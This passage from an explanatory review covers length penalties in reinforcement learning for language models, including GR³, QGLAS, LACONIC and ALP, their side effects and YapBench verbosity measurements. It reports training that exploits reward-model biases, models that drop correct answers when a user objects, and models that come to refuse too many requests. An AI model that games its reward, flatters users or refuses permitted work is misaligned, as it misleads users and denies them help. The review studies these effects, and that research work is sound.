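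A penalty below 1/950, or about 0.00105 per token, would fix this particular comparison by giving the right 1,000-token answer the higher reward. But even a low penalty can cause trouble in GRPO, which compares each answer with others to the same question. Suppose a group has two wrong answers, of 50 and 1,000 tokens, and the penalty is 0.0001 per token. Their rewards are −0.005 and −0.1. After GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, their advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if the short answer had been right and the long one wrong. The model learns to stop early on questions it can't solve. With the factor, both rewards are zero, so neither answer is reinforced.

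Li and colleagues, in the work on length inflation described earlier, express the difference through the centred reward, which is the reward minus the group's average. If R is the original reward and S is a length score that is higher for shorter answers, then

subtracting: (R − μ_R) + λ(S − μ_S)

multiplying: R(S − μ_S) + μ_S(R − μ_R) − cov(R, S)

where μ is a group average and λ is the strength of the penalty. In the first formula, length has the same weight for every answer. In the second, its weight is R, so length has little influence on answers that score badly.

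In one set of experiments, subtracting a length penalty from the reward quickly shortened answers and worsened task performance at every strength tested. The Kimi k1.5 penalty, which depends on an answer's length relative to the others in its group, made training collapse, so the researchers left it out of their comparison.

Some earlier methods avoid the problem by applying the length penalty only to correct answers. If rewards are always 0 or 1, this is equivalent to multiplying the reward by a length-based factor. Reward models give graded scores with no clear line between right and wrong, but multiplying those scores by such a factor applies the same idea.

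### Group Relative Reward Rescaling

Li and colleagues call their version Group Relative Reward Rescaling, or GR³. The new reward is

R_new = R × 1 / (1 + α × L / L̄)

where L is the answer's length, L̄ is the average length of the group's answers to the same prompt, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With α = 0.33, the value they chose, an answer of average length keeps 75 per cent of its reward and one twice as long keeps 60 per cent. Because L̄ comes from the model's own answers to each prompt, questions that need longer working automatically allow longer answers.

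A high α can make training discourage even very good answers. To choose it, Li and colleagues imagine an answer with the highest reward in its group and an average length, and require that its new reward be at least the group's average:

R_max / (1 + α) ≥ average of R_new

They measure how often this holds in a short trial at the start of training, then choose the largest α for which it holds at least about 99.9 per cent of the time.

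The condition protects answers of average length, but not longer ones. Suppose 15 of 16 answers are right and most are close to average length. The average new reward is about 0.71. A right answer 1.5 times as long as average gets only 0.67, so training makes it less likely. If all 16 are right, they differ only in length, and GR³ leaves the group out of training.

The method also requires rewards that are never negative. If two bad answers each had a reward of −1, the longer one, with a factor of 0.6, would score −0.6, and the shorter one, with a factor of 0.9, would score −0.9, so the longer answer would do better. For chat, Li and colleagues therefore subtract the score of a reference answer from the reward model's score and use the logistic function to convert the difference to a number between 0 and 1.

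The table compares GR³ with ordinary GRPO and gives average length in tokens in brackets. The first three tests cover maths and code, and the last two cover chat.

| Test | Model | Before training | GRPO | GR³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 52.4 (13,213) | 57.1 (11,079) | 60.1 (7,923) |
| MATH-500 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 92.1 (3,994) | 92.1 (5,006) | 94.0 (1,764) |
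| LiveCodeBench | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 37.7 (11,496) | 42.4 (10,956) | 41.6 (7,504) |
| Arena-Hard | Qwen3-8B | 77.2 (1,171) | 90.6 (2,343) | 92.8 (1,178) |
| AlpacaEval | Qwen3-4B | 40.1 (737) | 33.9 (1,993) | 44.1 (859) |

The chat models ran without a separate reasoning stage, so their token counts measure response length. On Arena-Hard, GRPO doubled the length of Qwen3-8B's answers, while GR³ barely lengthened them and scored slightly higher. Li and colleagues suggest that GR³ sometimes beats GRPO because shorter outputs concentrate the learning signal on the steps that matter. This explanation fits the maths results but was made after the fact.

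### Quality sets the direction and length the size

In September 2026, Weng and colleagues identified a problem with applying any length adjustment before the algorithm compares answers within a group. A reward model's scores for good answers are often close together, so even a moderate adjustment can cause training to discourage an answer it should encourage.

The table illustrates this with invented scores for four answers to one prompt. For simplicity, each advantage is the reward minus the group's average, without dividing by the standard deviation. GR³ uses α = 0.33. The last column uses Weng and colleagues' method, Quality-Gated Length Advantage Shaping (QGLAS).

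| Score | Tokens | Advantage from quality alone | Advantage with GR³ | Advantage with QGLAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | 1,200 | +0.030 | −0.050 | +0.030 |
| 0.70 | 600 | +0.010 | +0.033 | +0.024 |
| 0.68 | 600 | −0.010 | +0.017 | −0.010 |
| 0.66 | 600 | −0.030 | +0.001 | −0.030 |

Although the group meets Li and colleagues' condition for choosing α, training with GR³ would discourage the best answer and encourage the other three, because the best answer is longer than average.

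QGLAS calculates the advantages from quality first and then adds a bonus:

A_new = A + λ × h

The number h lies between 0 and 1. It is above zero only if the answer already has a positive advantage and is shorter than the average answer with a positive advantage. All other advantages stay the same. A bonus can't make a positive advantage negative, so quality alone determines whether training encourages or discourages an answer.

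The strength λ depends on how far apart the good answers are in quality:

λ = s_all × [β_min + (β_max − β_min) × (1 − s₊ / s_all)]

Here s_all is the gap between the group's highest score and its lower quartile, and s₊ is the gap between the highest and lowest scores among answers with positive advantages. When these answers have nearly equal scores, s₊ is small and brevity counts for more than when one answer is much better than the others. The developer chooses β_min and β_max.

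In the table, the answers with positive advantages average 900 tokens, so the second answer is a third shorter than average. If h reaches its maximum of 1 at half the average length, the second answer has h = 0.67. With β_min = 0.3 and β_max = 0.6, the values Weng and colleagues used in their main Qwen3-4B runs, λ is 0.021 and the bonus is 0.014. This narrows the gap between the second answer and the first but does not close it.

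Weng and colleagues applied GR³ to stored groups of answers to see how often it reverses the direction of training. It reversed the sign of 11.7 per cent of advantages with graded scores, but only 0.3 per cent with the same scores converted to 0 or 1. Reversals may therefore matter little for maths and much more for chat or writing.

Weng and colleagues then retrained with GR³ but set every reversed advantage to zero. GR³ kept 86.8 per cent of the quality gain, up from 75.5 per cent, at about the same length. QGLAS kept 102.0 per cent, so reversals seem to account for roughly two-fifths of the gap between the methods. The strength of the bonus also matters, since QGLAS kept only 82.0 per cent of the gain when they used one fixed strength for every group, even though it reversed no advantages.

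QGLAS also worked with two other sources of reward, a language model that graded answers against a list of criteria and one that gave an overall score. In both cases it kept 99.4 per cent of the gain with 28 to 29 per cent fewer tokens. These figures are averages, and results differed between tasks. Scores on difficult prompts were 0.6 points lower for Qwen3-4B and 0.9 lower for GLM-4.7-Flash than with training on quality alone, while scores for creative writing were 2.3 and 1.2 points higher.

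### A token budget with an adjustable charge

For tasks with checkable answers, a developer may know how many tokens the service can afford and want the best accuracy within that limit. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, let the developer set an average budget of B tokens. An answer costs nothing extra until it exceeds the budget:

cost = max(0, (L − B) / B)

training reward = r − λ × cost

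where r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. After each batch, the algorithm updates the charge λ according to the batch's average length L̄:

λ ← λ + η × (L̄ / B − 1)

The length penalty rises when the average answer is longer than the budget and falls when it is shorter. The step size η controls how quickly the penalty changes. When the penalty is zero, the training is ordinary GRPO.

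LACONIC subtracts its charge, so it needs a safeguard against rewarding short wrong answers. Liu and colleagues cap λ at

Λ = B / (L_max − B)

where L_max is the maximum length allowed in training. With a budget of 2,000 and a maximum of 4,000 tokens, the cap is 1. A right answer of 4,000 tokens has a cost of 1, so its reward stays above zero for any λ below the cap. A wrong answer within the budget scores exactly zero, so it can't win. However, if every answer in a group is wrong, the algorithm still favours those that stay within the budget over those that exceed it.

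Applying no length penalty below the budget also keeps training stable. When Liu and colleagues used a penalty that kept decreasing as outputs got shorter than the budget, the outputs collapsed to extremely short, degenerate text early in training.

The next table gives average percentage accuracy on four maths tests, with the average number of tokens in brackets. The budget was 2,000 tokens for the first model and 1,500 for the second.

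| Model | Before training | GRPO | LACONIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 51.1 (5,176) | 48.4 (3,484) | 50.3 (2,462) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | 46.7 (9,940) | 44.5 (4,892) | 44.6 (2,914) |

Liu and colleagues report that LACONIC preserves or improves accuracy with outputs over 50 per cent shorter, but this combines two different comparisons. LACONIC maintained accuracy relative to GRPO, with outputs only 29 and 40 per cent shorter. Relative to the starting models, its outputs were 52 and 71 per cent shorter, but average accuracy fell by 0.8 and 2.1 points, and accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition problems fell by 4.0 and 5.8 points. The length penalty accounts for only part of the reduction, since GRPO shortened outputs by 33 and 51 per cent without one. GRPO's reduction probably occurred because training cut answers off at about 4,000 tokens.

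They also prove that training with the clipped cost can lose at most B / L_max in accuracy compared with the best model that meets the budget. For a budget (B) of 2,000 and a maximum length (L_max) of 4,000, that is 50 percentage points, so the bound provides little reassurance at the settings they used. They partly acknowledge this by calling the bound conservative.

### Penalties scaled to difficulty

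A fixed limit applies equally to questions that need very different amounts of working. In a comparison by Li and colleagues, accuracy on MATH-500 was only slightly lower with a limit of 4,000 tokens than with GRPO, at 86.5 per cent compared with 87.2. On the harder AIME 2024 problems, it was 32.5 per cent compared with 41.0.

The Adaptive Length Penalty (ALP) makes the charge depend on how often the model answers a question correctly. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, give its reward as

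R = r − β × L × max(p, 1/G)

where p is the share of right answers among the G answers to the question, and β sets the overall strength. With β = 0.0001 and G = 16, a 1,000-token answer costs 0.094 if 15 of the 16 answers are right, but only 0.0125 if two are. The model can therefore work at length on hard questions without losing much reward.

Under this formula, subtracting for length can still make a long right answer score below a short wrong one. If 15 of 16 answers to a question are right, a right answer of 16,000 tokens would score 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. Nohara and colleagues allowed answers of about that length in training. Their first run with β = 0.0001 became unstable and failed, but a second run with the same settings succeeded. They trace the failure to a sudden mismatch between the software that generated the answers and the software that updated the model, so the reward may not have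 contributed to it.

Another approach, RLOO-LP, charges only right answers and compares each one's length with that of other right answers to the same question:

R = r × [1 − α × σ((L − mean length) / standard deviation of length)]

Here σ is the logistic function. A right answer always scores above zero if α is below 1. But comparing lengths within each question can also reduce accuracy on easy questions. When Li and colleagues tried this penalty with α = 0.2, accuracy on AIME 2024 was 41.3 per cent, about the same as with GRPO. On MATH-500 it was 60.5 per cent, compared with 87.2 per cent with GRPO. They attribute the drop to a bias towards shallow reasoning on easier problems.

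### The best reasoning length

These methods penalise length in different ways, but none establishes how long a model's reasoning should be. To study this, Nohara and colleagues trained many versions of each of three small models, with 1.5 to 4 billion parameters, using different methods and penalty strengths. They tested the models on four maths and two coding benchmarks.

In many cases, accuracy rose with average response length, peaked, and then flattened or fell. On AIME 2024, the best version of Qwen3-4B-Base trained with ALP reached 24.7 per cent accuracy with about 6,600 tokens, while the version trained without a penalty reached 19.5 per cent with more than 12,000. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B showed the same pattern with ALP, RLOO-LP and a third method that gives more weight to shorter correct answers, so the pattern does not depend on one formula.

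Two of the models were exceptions on AIME 2025, the hardest of the maths tests. Their accuracy kept rising over the whole range of lengths, from 27.4 to 35.6 per cent for Qwen3-1.7B and from 13.3 to 21.5 per cent for Qwen3-4B-Base. Nohara and colleagues think these models may not have reached the length at which accuracy would start to fall. The version of Qwen3-1.7B trained without a penalty also matched or slightly exceeded the best version trained with ALP.

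Tests on the DeepSeek model gave little support to two simple explanations for the pattern. The pattern remained when every version had the same training time, so versions with short outputs don't seem to do worse just because they process fewer tokens in training. Doubling the limit of 32,000 tokens changed little, so running into the limit doesn't seem to be the main reason long answers do worse.

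Their explanation is that longer reasoning makes the model's most common answer more accurate but its individual answers more varied. An invented example with two questions shows how both can happen.

| | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 90% right | 60% right |
| Question 2 | 20% right, 50% agree on one wrong answer | 40% right, the rest spread over many wrong answers |
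| Average accuracy of a single answer | 55% | 50% |
| Questions whose most common answer is right | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

Longer reasoning lowers the accuracy of a single answer from 55 to 50 per cent, but makes the most common answer right for both questions. In the experiments, the most common answer generally kept getting more accurate at lengths where single answers had stopped improving.

The best length therefore depends on how people use the model. A moderate length works best when the model answers once. A system that generates many answers and takes a vote may benefit from longer reasoning, although it has to generate the extra tokens for every answer. These results cover reasoning on problems with definite answers, and the best length for a visible explanation could follow a different pattern.

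### What a developer must supply

The methods differ in what a developer has to know or prepare before training. For each method whose creators reported detailed results, the table lists these requirements and a weakness that the results revealed.

| Method | What it needs in advance | Weakness in its creators' results |
|---|---|---|
| Edited pairs | A model that can change length without changing meaning, and a way to check its rewrites | Adjusting only a small set of added weights, instead of the whole reward model, left the length bias in place |
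| FiMi-RM | A reward model whose length bias is visible in the training data | When the longer answer was the better one, accuracy fell by 7 points with Qwen and 12 with Gemma |
| GR³ | Rewards that are never negative, and a trial run to choose α | With α = 1, it acted like a plain length penalty and improved little on the starting model |
| QGLAS | A range for the strength of the bonus | Instruction-following scores fell by about 1 point relative to training on quality alone |
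| LACONIC | A token budget, a maximum length and checkable answers | Halving the budget from 2,000 to 1,000 tokens lowered accuracy from 50.3 to 47.1 per cent |

FiMi-RM lowers accuracy on pairs where the longer answer was better. This is partly intended, because the reward model can no longer get those pairs right just by favouring length. Accuracy on pairs where the shorter answer was better rose by 9 points with Qwen and 19 with Gemma, and overall accuracy changed by less than a point.

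LACONIC's budget is the easiest requirement to relate to a practical need, such as a limit on cost or waiting time. But the budget applies to the average length over the training questions, and outputs can exceed it on harder questions. Trained with a budget of 2,000 tokens, DeepScaleR-1.5B averaged 1,556 tokens on the MATH test and 3,976 on AIME 2024.

The other methods require a setting that does not directly correspond to a number of tokens, and Nohara and colleagues found that the best penalty strength varied between methods and models. A developer may therefore have to train several versions to find the best strength. In Weng and colleagues' experiments, each training run took 160 to 240 GPU-hours with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and 576 to 864 with the larger GLM model.

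## What else changes when length is penalised

Developers usually judge a length penalty by how much it shortens responses and how well the model then scores on a few tests. A penalty that does well on both can still change something nobody measured, such as how confidently the model words its answers.

Lamparth and colleagues call one form of this problem reward bias substitution: a developer removes one bias from the reward, and training then exploits another bias that is correlated with it. For example, a model could answer a question about the Peace of Westphalia in two ways:

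- Hedged: "I think it was signed in 1648, but I'm not certain, so please check a reliable source."
- Confident: "It was signed in 1648."

Suppose a reward model gives a hedged answer 0.5 points for its extra length and takes away 0.4 for its uncertain tone. The hedged answer then scores 0.1 higher than a shorter, confident one. If the developer removes the reward for length, the hedged answer scores 0.4 lower, and training will favour the confident answer. The penalty for uncertainty has not changed, but the reward for length no longer offsets it.

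A length penalty might also favour responses that tell people what they want to hear. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight models to Reddit posts whose writers, according to other users, had behaved badly. Responses that sided with the writer were on average 124.5 characters shorter than those that did not, after controlling for the model and the post.

### An experiment with three penalty strengths

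To test for substitution, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, with GRPO on general requests from a dataset called UltraFeedback. The reward was

reward = R(x, y) − c × L / 100

where R is the score from Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the reward models in Fein and colleagues' tests, and L is the number of tokens in the response. The penalty c was 0, 4 or 8, so at the highest setting 50 extra tokens cost 4 points. They trained four models at each setting, using different random seeds, for 600 steps each.

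The models then answered 1,000 multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU and 1,000 general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA. On TriviaQA, the models wrote their own answers and stated the probability that each was right. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked their answers against the reference answers.

| Measure | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
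| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

Steyvers and colleagues used AUROC to measure how well readers' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, with 0.5 meaning no better than chance. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy within ten bands of confidence.

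Training without a penalty left confidence and accuracy almost unchanged, so the penalty must have caused the later decline. With a penalty of 8, the changes in all four TriviaQA measures were statistically significant.

Most of the overconfidence added by the length penalty comes from lower accuracy, although Lamparth and colleagues describe the result as length traded for overconfidence. Without a penalty, average confidence was 24 percentage points above accuracy. With the strongest penalty, it was 43 points above. Of that 19-point increase, 15 points come from the fall in accuracy and 4 from the rise in confidence.

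The amount of shortening also matters. Training without a penalty had added only 12 tokens to the average response, and the penalty of 4 brought length back to about where it started. At that setting, the changes in confidence and accuracy were borderline or not statistically significant, which Lamparth and colleagues attribute to having only four runs per setting. The clear harm appeared with the penalty of 8, which made responses 11 per cent shorter than the original model's. A developer who only wants to stop training from making responses longer might therefore see much less harm.

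The size of the harm is uncertain too. The 95 per cent interval for TriviaQA accuracy with the strongest penalty runs from 0.29 to 0.52. The experiment used one small model, one reward model and one training dataset, and a single automatic judge marked all the TriviaQA answers.

The penalty in Lamparth and colleagues' study was also a plain subtraction, which GR³ and QGLAS avoid. The study did not test either method, so its result may not apply to them.

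Penalising length did not clearly increase flattery. When a user questioned a right answer, the models without a penalty switched to a wrong one 58 per cent of the time. The rate was 65 per cent with a penalty of 4 and 60 per cent with a penalty of 8, and these differences were not significant. The original model already switched 65 per cent of the time, which may have left little room for an increase.

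### Lost hedging and lost working

Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged hedging. They cite earlier findings that reward models give higher scores to confident statements and lower scores to correct answers that hedge. This could explain why stated confidence rose, but not why accuracy fell, because removing a hedge does not change whether an answer is correct.

The other obvious explanation is that a model that has learned to be brief may skip reasoning steps it needs. The MMLU result fits this, because the models answered those questions with a single letter and had no written reasoning to shorten. But TriviaQA mostly tests recall, and the models gave a guess and a probability together. A few sentences of reasoning would probably help less there than on a maths problem.

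The models may also have refused more questions. Lamparth and colleagues did not measure refusals but consider them an unlikely cause, partly because the judge compared answers with reference answers. However, such a judge would presumably mark a refusal as wrong, so refusals could still be a cause.

Another possibility is that the penalty outweighed the reward model's quality scores. GRPO compared four responses to each prompt. If their quality scores differed by 2 points and their lengths by 50 tokens, a penalty of 8 would make length count twice as much as quality, and the models would learn mainly to write shorter responses.

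Researchers could separate these explanations by counting refusals and hedges, and by asking the penalised models to write a paragraph of reasoning before each guess. If accuracy then recovered, it had probably fallen because the models stopped writing out their reasoning. To test whether training shifted from exploiting length to exploiting confidence, Lamparth and colleagues propose checking whether the reward model gives higher scores to more confident answers when prompt and length are held constant. They have not yet done this, so the shift remains an interpretation.

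Two other studies make this interpretation more plausible. In one, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) examined the same Skywork reward model by rewriting answers without changing their length. Of the 17 features they tested, the reward model favoured 10 that a stronger language model judged undesirable, including invented supporting details and a made-up quotation from a named official. The reward model therefore had other weaknesses that training could exploit, although the study did not measure confidence.

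Miao and colleagues (2025) tested a length penalty with PPO on three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The models' win rates still fell late in training, and the remaining problem was that they refused too many requests. If a length penalty can lead to overconfidence in one experiment and needless refusals in another, its side effects probably depend on the reward model and the starting model. However, Miao and colleagues gave only examples of the refusals and did not compare how often models refused when trained with and without the penalty.

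### Instructions to answer briefly

A user can also shorten answers without retraining the model, by instructing it to be brief. Giskard, a Paris company that tests AI systems, studied the effect of these instructions with its Phare benchmark. Its *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* describes tests of factual accuracy, resistance to misinformation, debunking and reliable use of tools, with people reviewing every test item.

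Giskard, as quoted by DIGIT, reports that instructions such as "answer this question briefly" made most of the tested models less reliable. In the worst cases, resistance to hallucination (inventing false information) fell by 20 per cent. Land Survival, a website reporting the story second-hand, gives falls from 84 to 64 per cent for Gemini 1.5 Pro and from 74 to 63 per cent for GPT-4o. If those figures are right, the 20 per cent drop is in percentage points.

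The Decoder reports Giskard's explanation that an accurate refutation often takes more words than the false claim. Suppose a user asks what year Einstein won the Nobel Prize for relativity. The short answer "1921" gives the right year but leaves the user believing that the prize was for relativity. Correcting the mistake takes another sentence, explaining that he won mainly for his work on the photoelectric effect.

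This is independent evidence that brevity can increase factual errors, but the cause may differ from that in the GRPO experiment. Most TriviaQA questions have no false premise to correct, and their answers are only a few words long. Unlike an instruction, which affects a single conversation, a training penalty changes how the model answers everyone.

The models in these reports are now old, so the effect of asking for a short answer could have changed. Giskard (2025) found that newer models were no better at resisting hallucination in general than models from a year and a half earlier, and that weakness remained at the end of 2025.

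Several results described earlier, including those for GR³ and NVIDIA's brevity reward, show that output can become shorter without becoming less accurate. These results come mostly from problems with long working, where a model can often cut repetition and needless checks, so they are weak evidence of how shorter output affects answers to questions with false premises or how well a model's confidence matches its knowledge.

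Short answers can still express uncertainty. Even the 9-word answers in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment stated how sure the model was. At the strongest penalty in the GRPO experiment, a five-token hedge would reduce the reward by only 0.4 points. If the reward model added more than 0.4 points for honest uncertainty, including the hedge would still increase the total reward.

### Why a fixed test set cannot identify a real fix

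A developer would like to detect such side effects before training, by testing the corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score from such a test can reliably distinguish four possible results of training:

- a real fix, in which answers improve and no other unwanted feature changes
- a fix with a side effect, in which answers improve but another unwanted feature changes
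- a displaced bias, in which another unwanted feature changes and answers do not improve
- an overcorrection, in which answers get worse without a change in another unwanted feature

To see why the proof works, suppose a developer has 1,000 test answers and calculates every score she can think of, including scores that use the true quality of each answer. These scores depend only on the reward model, the correction and the 1,000 answers, so they stay the same if she trains a different language model. But the result of training can depend on the language model, so the scores cannot determine that result.

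The next table adapts the example in the proof. The reward is the sum of length, confidence and quality, each measured in standard deviations, and the correction removes length from that sum. As in the earlier derivation, training raises a feature's average by its covariance with the reward, divided by the KL weight. The KL weight is 1 here, so removing length subtracts each feature's covariance with length from that feature's average. The four starting models differ only in how length relates to confidence and quality in their answers.

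| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Real fix |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Fix with a side effect |
| −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | Displaced bias |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Average length falls by one standard deviation in every row, and every score on the fixed test set is identical. In the third row, the starting model's longer answers are better and more cautious, so making them shorter also makes them worse and more confident.

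To find out which row applies, the developer has to look at answers produced with the reward model. She can train the language model briefly with and without the correction, or use each version of the reward model to pick the best of many candidate answers. She then compares the two sets of answers on quality and any other features that might have changed. Lamparth and colleagues prove that these measurements are sufficient, which follows almost directly from how they define the four results. The developer still needs a trustworthy measure of quality, and she will miss changes in features she did not think to measure.

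They recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and repeating the test with two or more starting models of different origins. If quality falls, the developer can try weaker versions of the correction. If one of them improves on the uncorrected reward, the original correction was too strong. If none does, the correction probably removed something useful, such as a reward for completeness.

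The theorem proves that these cases can exist, but not that they are common. It also assumes that the test answers come from a source other than the starting model. If they come from the starting model and the developer knows the KL weight, she can estimate the effects of training by giving more weight to high-scoring answers. The estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the starting model rarely produces.

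Fixed tests are still useful. Lamparth and colleagues cite Wen and colleagues (2025), who built ten reward models of varying quality and used other reward models to judge the results of optimising for each one. Accuracy on RewardBench correlated with those results at 0.75 when the reward model selected the best of several answers, and at 0.61 after PPO. A developer who chose a reward model by its test score would usually do better than one who chose at random, but could still pick one that gives poor results in training.

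### Re-tests of two published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues checked two existing methods for this gap between test scores and results: Huang and colleagues' regression on length and Fein and colleagues' removal of a length direction. They applied both to the five reward models Fein and colleagues had tested and used each model to choose the best of many candidate answers.

The regression nearly removed the correlation between reward and length across all AlpacaEval answers, but not among answers to the same prompt. The next table gives the within-prompt correlations for each reward model. Its last column gives the length-controlled win rate of answers chosen after the correction against those chosen before it.

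| Reward model | AlpacaEval, before | AlpacaEval, after | GSM8K, before | GSM8K, after | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.297 | +0.015 | 50.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | +0.030 | +0.146 | 48.7% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.022 | +0.112 | 50.1% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | −0.005 | +0.134 | 48.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | −0.024 | +0.074 | 51.2% |

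On AlpacaEval, the three Skywork models went from favouring longer answers to favouring shorter ones. On GSM8K maths problems, the four newer models, which had been almost neutral, came to favour longer solutions.

A likely reason is that the regression mixes differences between prompts with differences between answers to the same prompt. Requests for recipes might get longer answers and higher scores than yes-or-no questions, even if the reward model does not give higher scores to longer recipes. Subtracting the overall trend would then penalise the longer of two recipes. On maths problems the trend may be reversed, because hard problems tend to have long solutions and could also have low scores. The correction would then add points for length.

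The effects on quality were mixed and mostly small. Win rates fell significantly below 50 per cent for two reward models and rose significantly above it for two others. The largest loss was on GSM8K, where the accuracy of the AllenAI model's chosen answers fell from 71.5 to 67.9 per cent. Lamparth and colleagues did not measure confidence or other features in these tests, so they can't tell whether the losses came from the bias moving to another feature or from overcorrecting for length.

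Fein and colleagues' method did better. Besides improving the chosen answers, as described earlier, it moved the within-prompt correlations on AlpacaEval closer to zero for all five reward models. The comparison is not entirely neutral, since Fein and Lamparth co-wrote both papers. They also ran the regression at one standard strength without tuning it for each reward model, although Huang and colleagues had also used a single setting.

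### Missing measurements in 30 studies

Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published works on reducing biases in preference training. None reported enough evidence to show that a method had removed a bias without displacing it.

- In five, quality fell in at least one setting. For two of these, the regression and the direction removal, the evidence comes from the re-tests above.
- Twelve measured quality after training or selection and found an improvement, but did not check a stated list of other unwanted features.
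- The remaining 13 did not measure the change in quality at that stage.

The survey shows that researchers rarely look for side effects, but it doesn't measure how often side effects occur. Some of the 12 methods that improved quality may be real fixes, while others may also have made answers more confident or more flattering.

The most obvious omission is confidence, which none of the 30 works measured in the answers that the corrected rewards produced. A developer could measure it with little effort, since the TriviaQA test in the GRPO experiment needed only 1,000 questions with known answers and a request for a probability with each reply.

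## How long and complex the answers of released models are

Most of the training experiments described so far used small models that researchers had trained themselves. Measurements of released models are more useful for predicting the answers users will get from a product, but less useful for explaining the length of those answers. Some studies of released models measure length, and others measure excess length or complexity.

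### Excess length in YapBench

YapBench, which Borisov and colleagues published in January 2026, measures excess length. It has 304 English prompts for which a short answer is enough, in three categories:

- Category A (60 prompts): messages with too little content to answer, such as "help", "42" or a row of dots.
- Category B (126 prompts): factual questions with one short answer, such as who wrote *1984*.
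- Category C (118 prompts): requests for a single line of code, such as a command that counts the lines in a file.

The researchers wrote the shortest sufficient answer to each prompt as its baseline, and rewrote or dropped prompts they kept disagreeing about. In category A, the baseline is a brief request for clarification, or an acknowledgement if the user only wrote something like "thanks".

The score for a prompt is the number of characters by which the answer exceeds a baseline answer, or zero if it is no longer than the baseline. For "Freezing point of water in Celsius?", the baseline is "0", which is one character long. One answer gives the temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit, mentions standard atmospheric pressure and adds that impurities can shift the freezing point slightly. Borisov and colleagues count 147 characters in this answer, so its score is max(0, 147 − 1) = 146.

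A model's overall score, the YapIndex, is the average of its median scores in the three categories:

YapIndex = (median A + median B + median C) / 3

GPT-5 has medians of 272.5, 8.5 and 21, which give an index of 100.7. Medians keep a few very long answers from dominating the index. However, this means that a model that is usually brief but writes an essay for one prompt in ten can score as well as one that is always brief.

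The table gives results, in excess characters, for some of the 76 entries. The entries cover 62 models, 14 of which the researchers tested both with and without reasoning. The rows in the table are for the versions without optional reasoning.

| Rank | Model | YapIndex | A: unclear message | B: short fact | C: one line of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 22.7 | 18 | 36 | 14 |
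| 2 | Kimi K2 | 44.7 | 81 | 38.5 | 14.5 |
| 3 | GPT-4 | 51.2 | 44 | 28 | 81.5 |
| 4 | GLM-4.7 | 66.3 | 138.5 | 58.5 | 2 |
| 9 | GPT-5.2 | 86.8 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 |
| 11 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 97.0 | 217.5 | 50.5 | 23 |
| 30 | Gemini 3 Pro | 226.0 | 334.5 | 86.5 | 257 |
| 68 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 539.8 | 391 | 195.5 | 1,033 |
| 75 | GLM-4.6 | 930.7 | 1,064 | 410.5 | 1,317.5 |
| 76 | GLM-4.5 | 1,427.0 | 1,199.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 |

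GLM-4.5's index is 63 times that of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 model. The median index across the entries is about 274 characters, or roughly 45 English words more than the user needed.

Small differences in rank mean little because the scores are uncertain. Borisov and colleagues estimated this uncertainty by drawing 1,000 random samples from their prompts and recalculating each index. The 95 per cent interval for GLM-4.7 runs from about 25 to 107, which includes the scores of every model from second to fifteenth place.

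Many models are brief in one category and wordy in another. Grok 4 Fast has a median excess of 1.5 characters for code and 153.5 for facts, while GPT-4o has 395.5 for code and 48.5 for facts. Some of the strangest answers were to unclear prompts. When the whole prompt was "42", Gemini 3 Flash wrote about Douglas Adams, molybdenum, rainbows and the baseball player Jackie Robinson.

Some of the text that YapBench counts as excess is useful. Asked for the largest desert in the world, Gemini 3 Pro named Antarctica and explained that deserts are defined by low precipitation, not heat. A user who expected the Sahara might have distrusted a one-word answer. The benchmark also doesn't check whether answers are correct, so a wrong one-word answer would score as well as a right one. Its creators left out this check because they considered the questions trivial for any modern assistant.

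Switching on reasoning has no consistent effect on the visible answer. The index rose from 86.8 to 89.8 for GPT-5.2 and from 267 to 800 for Qwen-Plus, but fell from 426 to 215 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Borisov and colleagues exclude hidden reasoning only when the provider reports it separately, so some of these figures could include reasoning text.

They also estimate the cost of excess text by multiplying each model's excess tokens by its price per token. On this measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro is the most expensive, at 2.71 dollars per 1,000 prompts. GPT-4 has the third-lowest index but the ninth-highest cost, at 1.39 dollars, because its tokens are expensive.

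### Longer answers from uncertain models

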